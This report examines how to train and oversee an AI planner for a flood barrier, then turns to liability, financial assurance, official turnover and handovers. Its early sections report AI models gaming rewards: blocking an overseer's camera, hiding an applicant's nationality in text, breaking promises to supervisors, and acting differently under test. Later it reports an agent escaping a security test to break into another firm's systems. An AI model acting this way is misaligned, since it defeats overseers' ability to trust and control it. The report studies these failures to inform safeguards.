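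The third experiment used a small grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the one-step MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

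All three cases are small. The two with language models lasted only two steps, and the researchers did not compare ways of giving approval in realistic settings, which they left to later work.

### When the overseer sees less far than the AI

Training with MONA loses good ideas that the overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

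Suppose the overseer correctly values one flood scheme at £500m after costs. The planner could instead propose restoring a marsh, which is worth £900m, but the overseer understands only enough of the argument to value it at £300m. Training then favours the first scheme, and the city misses out on £400m. The same limit would protect the city if the marsh scheme were actually worth −£400m and only looked brilliant to the planner. MONA makes sense when nobody can reliably tell these two situations apart and the potential harm is much greater than the potential benefit. In Go, the rules determine who won, so there is little reason to accept this limit. For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised better monitoring instead of MONA.

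With help, an overseer can foresee consequences further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a research team or a prediction market could supply the approvals, even if each took weeks, because training need not happen in real time. But even at ten minutes each, 100,000 approvals would take one engineer about ten years, so a developer would have to train another model to imitate a smaller number of human judgements. The planner could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes within a single step.

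The overseer of a flood scheme should also ask whether a step is good engineering, not whether the finished plan will score well. In the loan case, prediction-market traders asked to predict the score might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high one, which would reward the trick.

Another difficulty is that people approve of actions partly because of what they expect those actions to achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. If overseers approve of higher walls because walls usually keep cities dry, a planner may learn to favour walls even where moving some homes would work better.

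### Why the two methods disagree

Farquhar and colleagues think that foresight feedback is safer than hindsight feedback for very capable models, which seems to contradict Liang and colleagues. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a simulated result. A second, fixed model read the rewritten application and made the loan decision. The first model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the application, and the second model used it in its decision.

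The two methods were designed to prevent different faults. Hindsight simulation makes it harder to earn a reward with one persuasive answer, and MONA removes the reward for steps that set up a later trick. MONA does not prevent persuasion, as its developers acknowledge.

Their results support the common precaution of keeping the planner's words out of the simulator's input. If a flood simulator used the planner's summary of the soil survey, the planner could learn to slant the summary, much as the loan model did. The authority should give the simulator the original survey instead. The planner would still choose the design, so it could still learn to exploit errors in the simulator's physics.

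### Does approval teach an AI to please its overseer?

Approval-based training rewards the AI for pleasing the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA model keeps an incentive to influence the source of approval. But other kinds of RL can have a similar effect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that the grader rewarded something else. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with these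 preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model follows the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though the change varied by test.

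The researchers checked the method on models whose behaviour they knew more about. The average gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The change was much smaller on Kimi K2.5, a second model trained to cheat. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on the open model Olmo 3, with versions from before and after the same broad type of training, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking, and the o3 result is little evidence about MONA because o3's training run did not use it.

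Training can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can recognise in the output itself,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and *s*

where *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Suppose half of the planner's reports are thorough, and training multiplies the probability of thorough reports by 1.5 and of careless ones by 0.5. If 80% of thorough reports and 20% of careless ones have a confident tone, the share of confident reports rises from 50% to 65% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%). The covariance is 0.15, and the overseer never rewarded confidence. In an experiment on a small Qwen model that was rewarded only for correct arithmetic,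 the equation closely matched changes in how far users' wrong hints swayed its answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards may help a model both in planning flood defences and in programming, while a trick specific to flood defences helps only with the first. The result depends on reward-seeking giving the model an advantage on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic.

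If the hypothesis is right, a flood authority could not avoid the problem just by giving the planner narrow final training. The planner would probably start as a general model that its developer had trained on many kinds of tasks. The authority should ask the developer whether it measured reward-seeking during that training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

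They also warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because punishing bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader checks. Some models recognise tests and choose the answer they expect evaluators to want, so good behaviour in a test before approval is weaker evidence of how the planner will behave afterwards.

### Choosing a signal for the barrier planner

The training signals differ mainly in who has to predict what will happen to the barrier. Training can also use early indicators, but a planner can learn to improve the indicators while making the long-term result worse.

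| Training signal | Who must foresee what | What the planner may learn instead | Best use for the barrier planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | Nobody, but results must arrive during training | To neglect anything later | Forecasts of construction costs and gate failures |
| Simulated decades | The simulator's builders, every process that matters | To exploit the simulator's errors | Comparing designs in several independent simulators |
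| Foresight feedback on a whole plan | The evaluator, the plan's results | To write persuasive reports | None as the main signal |
| Hindsight simulation | The simulator's builders, the results; the evaluator only judges them | To choose designs that the simulator overrates | Honest reporting of risks |
| Approval-based training | The overseer, whether each step will help | To take steps that merely look good | Choosing data, writing tests and drawing up the shortlist |

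No row of the table suits the whole job, so the developer could divide it. The developer can train the planner to forecast costs using old schemes, whose costs are already known. Evaluators could see a simulated storm before rating what the planner's reports said about the risk of failure. Engineers could approve the choice of storm records, the acceptance tests and the shortlist one at a time, without waiting to see how the finished design scores.

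The steps should be small enough for an engineer to judge. "Design the barrier" is too large, because the planner could hide a whole trick inside it. "Choose which 60 years of tide records to use" is about right, since an engineer can check whether the planner left out the worst storms.

The people who give approvals during training should not later sign off on the barrier, because the planner may have learned what persuades those particular officials. An authority that buys a finished planner cannot arrange any of this itself, but it can require the supplier to state in the contract which training signals it used, who gave the approvals and which simulators it relied on.

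## Deciding who answers and who pays decades later

A supplier can promise in its contract that it trained the planner properly, but the promise is worth little in 2075 if the supplier no longer exists. An *accountability gap* is a harm for which no person or organisation can be made to answer or pay. Answering means explaining a decision and accepting blame or discipline for it, while paying means compensating the people it harmed. Both get harder with time, so the authority has to arrange for them before it signs.

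### How the gap opens

After a flood in 2075, there may be nobody to hold responsible because no human controlled the planner's choice, because many people each contributed a little, or because the responsible people and firms are gone.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes normal use, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for faults. Learning machines create a problem of control because they change their own rules, and neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times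 will eventually fall, but could not have foreseen that particular wait.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. Matthias partly agrees, since he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, go further, arguing that people chose the permissions, training and deployment behind every "autonomous" act. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, reasons similarly about an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

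This reply works well for the barrier, because the planner only recommends and the official has months to examine its advice. The official may not have foreseen the planner's particular mistake, but Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that it is enough if an executive should have known that such mistakes were probable. Anyone who buys a planner today should know that it will make some. The reply is weaker for systems that act without approval and faster than anyone can check.

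Thompson had described the *problem of many hands* decades earlier, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In the case of the barrier, a developer trained the model, a supplier adapted it, surveyors measured the soil, one official signed, and later officials set the maintenance budget. Each may argue that if they had not done their part, someone else would have. Thompson rejects this excuse because if it cleared one person, it would clear all the others too.

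He also advises describing the failure narrowly. One surveyor may have skipped the boreholes on the north bank, for example, even if nobody alone caused the flood. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. A narrow description can turn a void into fragmented responsibility. But Thompson accepts that the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together.

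AI creates much of the control problem, but an authority can largely solve that by making a person answer for accepting the planner's advice. AI also adds to the number of contributors to a decision, although a complete log may record who did what more precisely than a committee's minutes. It contributes least to the disappearance of the responsible parties. An official who signs at 45 in 2027 would be 93 in 2075, whether or not AI designed the barrier. Evidence may be lost when a model is retired, but nobody could ever have sued the model. AI suppliers add some risk because they are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. For decisions that last decades, the disappearance of the responsible parties still deserves the most attention, because it can defeat a claim even when the evidence of fault is perfect.

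It also weakens deterrence. DeBardeleben points out that human operators know a bad decision may damage their careers, whereas an AI system has no career to lose. Over decades, this difference nearly disappears, because an official who will leave long before the first storm has almost as little to lose from it as the planner does.

Thompson proposes naming overseers who must watch for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes, so that people know in advance whom to blame if the overseers fail. For the barrier, this duty should belong to a post, such as chief engineer, so that each new holder takes it over. The chief engineer in 2060 could then be held responsible for ignoring cracks that appeared in 2058, though not for the choice made in 2027.

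### Claims that expire before the storm

A *limitation period* usually starts when damage happens or when the victim learns of it. An absolute cut-off, which British lawyers call a long-stop and American lawyers a statute of repose, runs from the act or the completion of the work. It can therefore end before there is any damage to sue over. Cut-offs let builders and insurers know when their liability ends, and they spare courts from relying on old memories, but they work badly for decisions whose effects take a long time to appear.

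In England and Wales, the *Limitation Act 1980* bars negligence claims, except those for personal injury, 15 years after the last negligent act, even if the damage has not happened yet. In the United States, cut-offs for construction claims range from 4 to 15 years, according to *Statutes of Limitations and Repose for Construction* by the law firm Saxe Doernberger & Vita. Only New York and Vermont have none, according to the National Law Review.

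The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. But their right to compensation expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury emerged too slowly for them to sue within ten.

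Suppose the supplier puts the planner on the market in early 2027, the official approves the barrier soon afterwards, and it opens in early 2035. The table applies each country's limits to the same barrier.

| Limit | Clock starts | Clock runs out | Chance that no severe storm has tested the barrier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability, 10 years | Planner reaches the market, 2027 | 2037 | 96% |
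| English negligence, 15 years | Faulty design approved, 2027 | 2042 | 87% |
| US construction claims, 4 to 15 years | Barrier completed, 2035 | 2039 to 2050 | 92% to 74% |
| EU product liability, slow-appearing injury, 25 years | Planner reaches the market, 2027 | 2052 | 71% |
| For comparison: the barrier's life, 100 years | Barrier opens, 2035 | 2135 | 13% |

Even the 25-year limit would probably not help flood victims, because it is for injuries that take years to show, such as some cancers. A drowning in 2050 would be an immediate injury, however old the defect that caused it.

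The directive has other gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the city could not recover its £2bn, and they cannot claim for property used only for business. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, which could help with gate-control software that keeps changing, but not with a planner that the supplier retired in 2029. If the liable firms are insolvent or have ceased to exist, governments may set up compensation schemes but need not.

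British product liability currently covers even less. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that strict liability typically applies to AI only inside a physical product, and that an AI system cannot itself be liable. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects negligence to be the main route for victims with no contract to rely on. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes covering standalone software and AI and extending the long-stop to 25 years for latent harm.

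The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability in September 2022, which the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* summarises. In certain cases, courts would have had to presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and a parliamentary committee later called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The formal withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. The Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help with evidence for the claims it covers. The abandoned proposal mainly concerned proof, so it would have done little for claims that came too late.

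An authority can avoid some cut-offs by contract. If a firm promises to pay for repairs whenever the foundations crack before 2085, it breaks that promise only when it refuses to pay. With careful drafting, the period for suing could therefore start decades after the design error, but the firm would still have to exist by then and have the money to pay.

### Holding back pay

*Deferred pay* is a bonus that an employer holds back for some years and can reduce if the employee's decisions turn out badly. *Clawback* lets the employer recover money it has already paid. UK regulators require both for senior bankers, but in October 2025 they cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior from as much as seven years to four.

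The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025) gives as one reason that, in recent years, 70% of adverse outcomes came to light within four years of the decision, and fewer than half within three. These figures cannot include undiscovered failures, so the true share may be lower. The regulators also wanted to bring UK rules closer to those of other countries and help banks compete for staff. Banks must still defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a large bonus and 60% of the rest, so £468,000 of a £1m bonus remains at risk.

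A four-year deferral would do little for the barrier, because the official would receive the last of a 2027 bonus in 2031, four years before the barrier opens. Even a seven-year deferral would end in 2034. The authority could defer the bonus until 2035 and tie it to how construction costs compare with the forecast in the approval file. Deferring it until 2085, the end of the average wait for a severe storm, would mostly reward or punish the official's heirs.

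### Setting money aside

A *decommissioning fund* collects money early for work at the end of a structure's life, such as dismantling an oil platform. A *surety bond* leaves the money with the firm, but a bank or insurer promises to pay if the firm fails to do the work. (It is unrelated to the government bonds that pension funds buy.)

Suppose the barrier will need new gates in 40 years, at a cost of £100m in today's prices. If a fund earns a return of *r* after inflation, the deposit needed now is £100m / (1 + *r*)⁴⁰, which is about £45m at 2% and £67m at 1%. If the authority deposits £45m and earns only 1%, the fund will be about a third short. The authority should therefore base *r* on what safe investments pay, not on the Treasury's official discount rate of 3%, which would lead it to deposit only £31m. Costs can also rise faster than general inflation. If construction costs rise one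 percentage point a year faster than other prices, the gates will cost about £149m.

Paying by instalments is easier but exposes the fund for longer to the risk that the payer fails. At a 2% return, £1.66m a year for 40 years also produces £100m. If the supplier makes the payments and goes bankrupt after ten years, the money already in the fund will grow to only £33m by year 40.

### How bonds failed for oil wells

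American oil and gas wells show how the public can end up paying for clean-up. Operators are supposed to plug wells they no longer use, and regulators demand bonds in case they don't. An orphan well has no responsible owner and no adequate plug. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the number of orphan wells at just under 118,000. There are another 250,000 to 740,000 undocumented wells, but most predate regulation, so they are not evidence that bonds failed. A 2021 law provided about $4.7bn of public money for clean-up, and by June 2025 agencies had used it to plug more than 10,500 wells. Records of a well's depth and materials are often missing, which is one reason to keep evidence for later claims and repairs.

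Bonds for offshore wells cover only a small part of the possible clean-up cost. In *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Interior Department held about $3.5bn in bonds against potential costs of $40bn to $70bn. Most companies will presumably pay for their own clean-up, so bonds need not cover all of it. But in June 2023, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were already overdue for decommissioning.

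The minimum bond for an oil and gas lease on federal land was $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*. Consumer prices rose about tenfold in that time. An operator could also cover all its wells on federal land nationwide with a single $150,000 bond, according to an earlier GAO review. For an operator with 1,000 wells, that was $150 a well. By comparison, figures from IEEFA, an energy research institute, imply that Texas spent an average of about $12,000 on each of the 47,757 orphan wells it plugged between 1984 and March 2026.

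No flat sum would have worked well, because costs vary so much. In *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), Raimi and Cilento found that cleaning up a site could cost anywhere from $1,000 to more than $1m. They put total costs at roughly $145m and benefits at only $30m to $40m, though they warn that the data are very limited. Cleaning up the worst wells would still be worthwhile. A fund for the barrier should therefore let a later authority spend the gate money on another flood defence if new gates are no longer worth buying.

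Governments can also weaken these protections later. A 2024 rule required offshore companies to provide about $6.9bn in bonds, but in March 2026 the Interior Department proposed rolling it back, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* reports. In June it also proposed lower bonds for wells on federal land, according to World Oil's *DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal* (2026). New Mexico's regulators, by contrast, voted in July to require more financial backing for high-risk sites. The industry was unhappy, as Lee (2026) reported in *Oil industry frets over New Mexico plan to avoid abandoned wells*.

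The Interior Department expected its offshore proposal to save companies about $484m a year, or roughly 7% of the value of the bonds. At that rate, a £100m bond for the barrier's gates would cost £7m a year, and the fees would exceed the £45m deposit within seven years. A large contractor might pay less than a small oil producer, but over 40 years a fund is probably cheaper than a bond. The authority should base the amount on the barrier's own costs, collect it when it signs the contract, and keep it where neither the supplier nor a later minister can easily take it.

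### Insuring against a flood

The barrier will almost certainly need new gates, but it may never fail in a storm. Setting aside £4bn for the damage from such a failure would cost twice as much as the barrier, so insurance makes more sense. If there is a 5% chance that the barrier is too low and a 2% chance of a severe storm each year, the expected damage is £4m a year (0.05 × 0.02 × £4bn). The premium would have to be higher, because the insurer must be able to pay £4bn at once.

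*Long-tail insurance* covers claims that may arrive many years after the insurer sold the policy. In the early 1990s, asbestos claims on policies from decades earlier helped bring the Lloyd's of London insurance market close to collapse. Most liability policies cover either harm that occurs during the policy period or claims that victims make during it. Either way, a one-year policy from 2027 would not pay for a flood in 2075. Somebody would have to renew the cover every year, and the insurer could raise the price or withdraw.

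Insurance is even harder when cities use copies of the same planner. For thirty coastal cities, expected damage is £120m a year whether or not they share a planner. But if they share one and it makes a mistake, all their barriers are too low at once, and average damage rises to £2.4bn a year. An insurer that based its premiums on the £120m would then soon run out of money.

Taxpayers would probably have to cover a loss that large. The authority should have ministers accept this in writing before construction starts, because they may otherwise assume the private insurance covers every loss.

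### Would long liability stop good projects?

Making builders liable for a century can discourage them from building. Suppose a contractor expects to make £100m from the barrier. There is an 87% chance of at least one severe storm in 100 years. If there is also a 5% chance that the barrier is too low, liability for £4bn of damage has an expected cost of about £173m before discounting. A careful contractor would refuse the job or raise its price. A higher price is not necessarily wasteful, since the city would otherwise bear the risk itself. But a company with £20m of assets can lose no more than £20m, so it might still bid. Unlimited liability could therefore drive away the firms best able to pay. A fixed cap backed by a deposit would reduce this problem.

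Officials have even less reason to take the risk. At a 3% discount rate, the barrier's benefits exceed its cost by £530m, but officials receive none of that and could be blamed for a failure. Refusing is safer for them, because few people would trace a flood in 2075 to a refusal in 2027. The authority should therefore hold officials to account for refusals as well as approvals. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly concluded that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

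Judging officials by the care they took instead of the outcome would also make them less afraid to approve good projects. It is fairer too, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A barrier designed to withstand a storm with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year has about a 10% chance of facing a storm at least that severe within a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). If thirty cities built barriers to that standard, about three could flood within that time even if nobody made a mistake.

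Reviewers can judge an official's care long before the outcome is known. Within a year of approval, while the official is still in the job, an independent reviewer could check whether the official tested the planner on old schemes, obtained separate forecasts and answered the engineers who disagreed. A reviewer in 2075 would already know about the flood, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The EU directive guards against one such mistake by not treating a product as defective merely because a better one came out later.

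Reviews of care can turn into box-ticking. Two respondents to the UK bank-pay consultation warned of a "tick-list" mentality if regulators made senior managers formally accountable for listed priorities. An official could likewise complete every required check on the planner without understanding the results. The reviewer should therefore ask the official to explain, without the planner's help, why the barrier was better than higher embankments.

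If everyone took proper care and the barrier still fails, the flooded residents get nothing under negligence law. Compensation should therefore not depend on finding someone to blame. Soon after the decision, the authority can hold officials and engineers accountable for the care they took. It can have a fund, an insurer or the state pay for any later damage, whether or not anyone was at fault.

If compensation doesn't depend on blame, investigators may stop asking who made the mistakes. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals, which he thinks made its report less useful to later decision-makers. Investigators of a flood in 2075 should still establish who made which mistake, even if the fund has already paid and the person responsible is dead.

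## Handing over between overseers and keeping usable records

Investigators of a flood in 2075 will depend on evidence that about ten successive officials have kept and understood. The soil survey and the contract go into a file, but the official who approves the barrier in 2027 may also know that one surveyor was uneasy about the north bank, that higher embankments were nearly chosen instead, and which of the contractor's promises to doubt. Heinzel and Tobin call this tacit knowledge in *Managing Turnover*, a plan for a survey of World Bank staff. They argue that a badly managed handover leaves the successor with little more than documents from which to reconstruct it.

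### What happens when experienced people leave

Badly run organisations tend to lose more staff, so it is hard to tell whether turnover causes poor results or follows from them. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) avoids this problem by studying close mayoral elections in Brazil, where mayors control many public jobs. Towns where the ruling party barely lost should resemble towns where it barely won, apart from the change of party. Test scores in schools the mayor controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in towns with a new party.

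In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues reported that a change of party raised the replacement rate within a year by 28 percentage points for headteachers and 11 for teachers. Test scores fell by about a third as much as some of the most successful school reforms, such as smaller classes, raise them. Other schools in the same towns saw no change in staffing or scores, so a local recession cannot explain the result, and spending did not fall. The new headteachers were less experienced, but this explained only part of the fall in scores. Staff also reported less training and collaboration, which suggests that the upheaval itself did harm.

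Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result but, using the same method, found no effect on test scores in Chile. The harm may depend on how many people a new leader can replace. If so, a change of mayor should do much less harm to a flood authority whose engineers keep their jobs.

Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that politicians who lose an election also reshuffle staff before they leave office, so disruption can begin before the handover. Earlier work cited by Heinzel and Tobin linked unexpected changes of World Bank project leader to worse procurement and more complaints to the bank's Inspection Panel. In World Bank education projects with high-quality supervision, however, the Center for Global Development found that the chance of a satisfactory outcome declined only slightly as the number of education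 ministers rose.

### How long British officials really stay

The Institute for Government's *Moving on* estimates that excessive turnover costs the UK civil service up to £74m a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. It considers the indirect costs, such as weaker policy, even higher. The Treasury's welfare policy team changed almost entirely in three years.

The institute later corrected its statement that senior officials stay in post for less than two years on average. The figure was the average time they had served so far. Someone halfway through a six-year term has served three years. If everyone served terms of equal length and started at evenly spaced times, the full term would be twice the average time served so far. On those assumptions, the Ministry of Defence's figure of 2.1 years for the leaders of its major programmes could mean terms of about 4.2 years. If leaders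 were instead equally likely to leave at any moment, however long they had served, the average term would be 2.1 years.

The same distinction applies to an earlier answer to Parliament. Chalk (2023), in *Armed Forces*, said that the current leaders of major defence programmes had served 20 months on average and that the ministry expected them to stay at least three years. These statements could both be true if every leader's term lasted 40 months.

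NISTA (2026), which oversees the UK government's largest projects, gives military projects an average forecast length of 20.3 years. That is long enough for about ten leaders who each stay 2.1 years, and about five even if each stays 4.2. Civil Service World's *NAO highlights continued turnover of major project leaders across government* reports an older National Audit Office finding that only four of the 73 projects that had been in the government's portfolio since it began had kept the same leader throughout.

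The Institute for Government reports that the share of civil servants who left or changed department fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25. Most of the drop came from fewer moves between departments, which recruitment freezes may explain, and nobody publishes figures for moves within departments. The institute wants the government to let people earn more without changing jobs and to set minimum terms, as the Foreign Office does for some posts. These measures might keep the barrier's overseer in post for eight years instead of five, which would help but still fall far short of 2085.

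### Why some turnover helps

An official who approved the barrier has little desire to find out that it was a mistake, and one who has worked with the same contractor for 15 years may stop asking awkward questions. Heinzel and Tobin found that 45 of the 54 main international organisations in development refer to staff rotation or mobility in public documents. One purpose of rotation is to stop staff from growing too close to the people they supervise.

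The best evidence that newcomers notice more comes from company accounts. In *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, Singer and Zhang (2018) studied American companies that had to correct their published figures, comparing how long the audit firm had been in place when an error began with how many years the error lasted. During an auditor's first ten years, errors lasted about 2% longer for each extra year of tenure. After ten years, further tenure made no clear difference.

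The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find new auditors, whatever the state of their accounts. Errors at those companies came to light sooner than similar errors at companies that kept their auditor. This is good evidence that a fresh look helps uncover errors, although auditors who took on Andersen clients that year had unusual reasons to be suspicious.

Most earlier studies linked longer tenure to better audits. Singer and Zhang suspect that these studies reversed cause and effect, because companies with poor accounts change auditors more often. Their own sample is limited to errors that somebody eventually found. Changing only the lead partner within the same audit firm, as US rules require every five years, seems to do little for quality, although the audit takes more hours afterward.

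Overlapping overseers' terms may preserve some of the benefits of both continuity and rotation. *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* found that audits signed by two partners had more corrections before publication and fewer restatements afterwards when the partners changed at different times instead of together. This association may not be causal, since better-run firms might also plan their rotations better.

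The officials overseeing the barrier change every five years, so the authority is more likely to lack knowledge of past decisions than fresh perspectives. It could appoint two overseers whose five-year terms start two and a half years apart, so that each newcomer joins someone who already knows the barrier's history. The rotation rule should apply to the outside engineers and auditors, who might otherwise check the same barrier for decades.

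### A handover, step by step

Hospitals have tested handovers more carefully than most organisations, because doctors hand over their patients at every shift change. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a five-step procedure called I-PASS in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. A flood official could adapt the five steps.

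| Step | In the hospital | For the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick each patient is | Which decisions could do the most harm, with the barrier at the top |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | Why the authority chose the barrier, what has changed since, and its present condition |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do | Tasks with dates and names, such as the count of gate failures due in 2045 |
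| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | What to do if the sea has risen more than 15 cm by 2042 |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the main points | The successor argues the case for and against the barrier, and the predecessor corrects any mistakes |

The last step is the easiest to skip. A successor can sit through an hour's briefing without understanding all of it, but having to explain why the authority rejected higher embankments will reveal what they missed.

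Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100. Harm from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. The spoken handover took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study compared each hospital with itself in the same months a year earlier, without a control group, so something else might have improved care. But the hospitals started at different times, and harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes another explanation less likely. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-play and observation by senior doctors, so a flood authority that copied only the five headings should expect a smaller improvement.

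A later project introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, including ones that treat adults, and Harvard Medical School reports that adverse events fell by almost half. That figure is less reliable than the first because the junior doctors reported the events themselves, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022).

### From a night shift to a century

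The fixed order, the contingency plans and the restatement by the receiver should work as well for a flood barrier as for a patient. But flood officials lack other advantages that hospitals have. A doctor who forgets something can phone a colleague the next morning, and the effects of a bad handover often show within hours. Doctors also hand over so often that they get good at it. A flood official receives one handover and gives one, five years apart, and a missing fact may go unnoticed until a storm comes.

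Small losses also accumulate. Twenty officials in a row make 19 handovers. If each passed on 95% of what mattered and relied only on the predecessor's account, about 38% would reach the last official (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.377). At 99%, about 83% would. Every new official should therefore read the original 2027 file as well as the latest summary, so that errors in one summary aren't carried into the next.

Some officials will leave without any handover, through illness, dismissal or a sudden promotion. If one departure in ten is sudden, the chance of at least one sudden departure among 19 is 86%. The authority could rehearse for this once a year by having a deputy run the post for a week from the file alone, then adding to the file anything the deputy had to ask about.

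### Successors who never did the work by hand

Even a perfect handover fails if the successor cannot tell a good design from a bad one. People can lose this kind of judgment through lack of use, which is called *deskilling*. For example, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may gradually stop noticing what a contract leaves out. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising the work that the system now does for them.

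The article's main experimental evidence comes from flight simulators, where professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time in some scenarios although they had the information to catch them. That shows people trusting a machine too much rather than losing a skill. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues measured skill more directly. It reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI system, and in about 22% of those done without it afterwards. A change in the mix of patients might account for part of the drop.

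Those doctors had the skill to begin with. Suppose that every engineer at the flood authority has designed embankments by hand when the planner arrives in 2027, that their ages are evenly spread, and that careers last 30 years. Half will have retired by 2042 and all by 2057, when the barrier is only 22 years old. From then on, nobody on the staff will have designed an embankment without the planner unless the authority has arranged for them to do so.

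*The oversight paradox* proposes regular work without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. If the authority builds 40 sections of embankment a year, it could have two of them designed by hand, each by a team of four engineers, so that eight engineers practise every year. Hand design is slower, and some old skills, such as using a slide rule to check a planner, aren't worth keeping.

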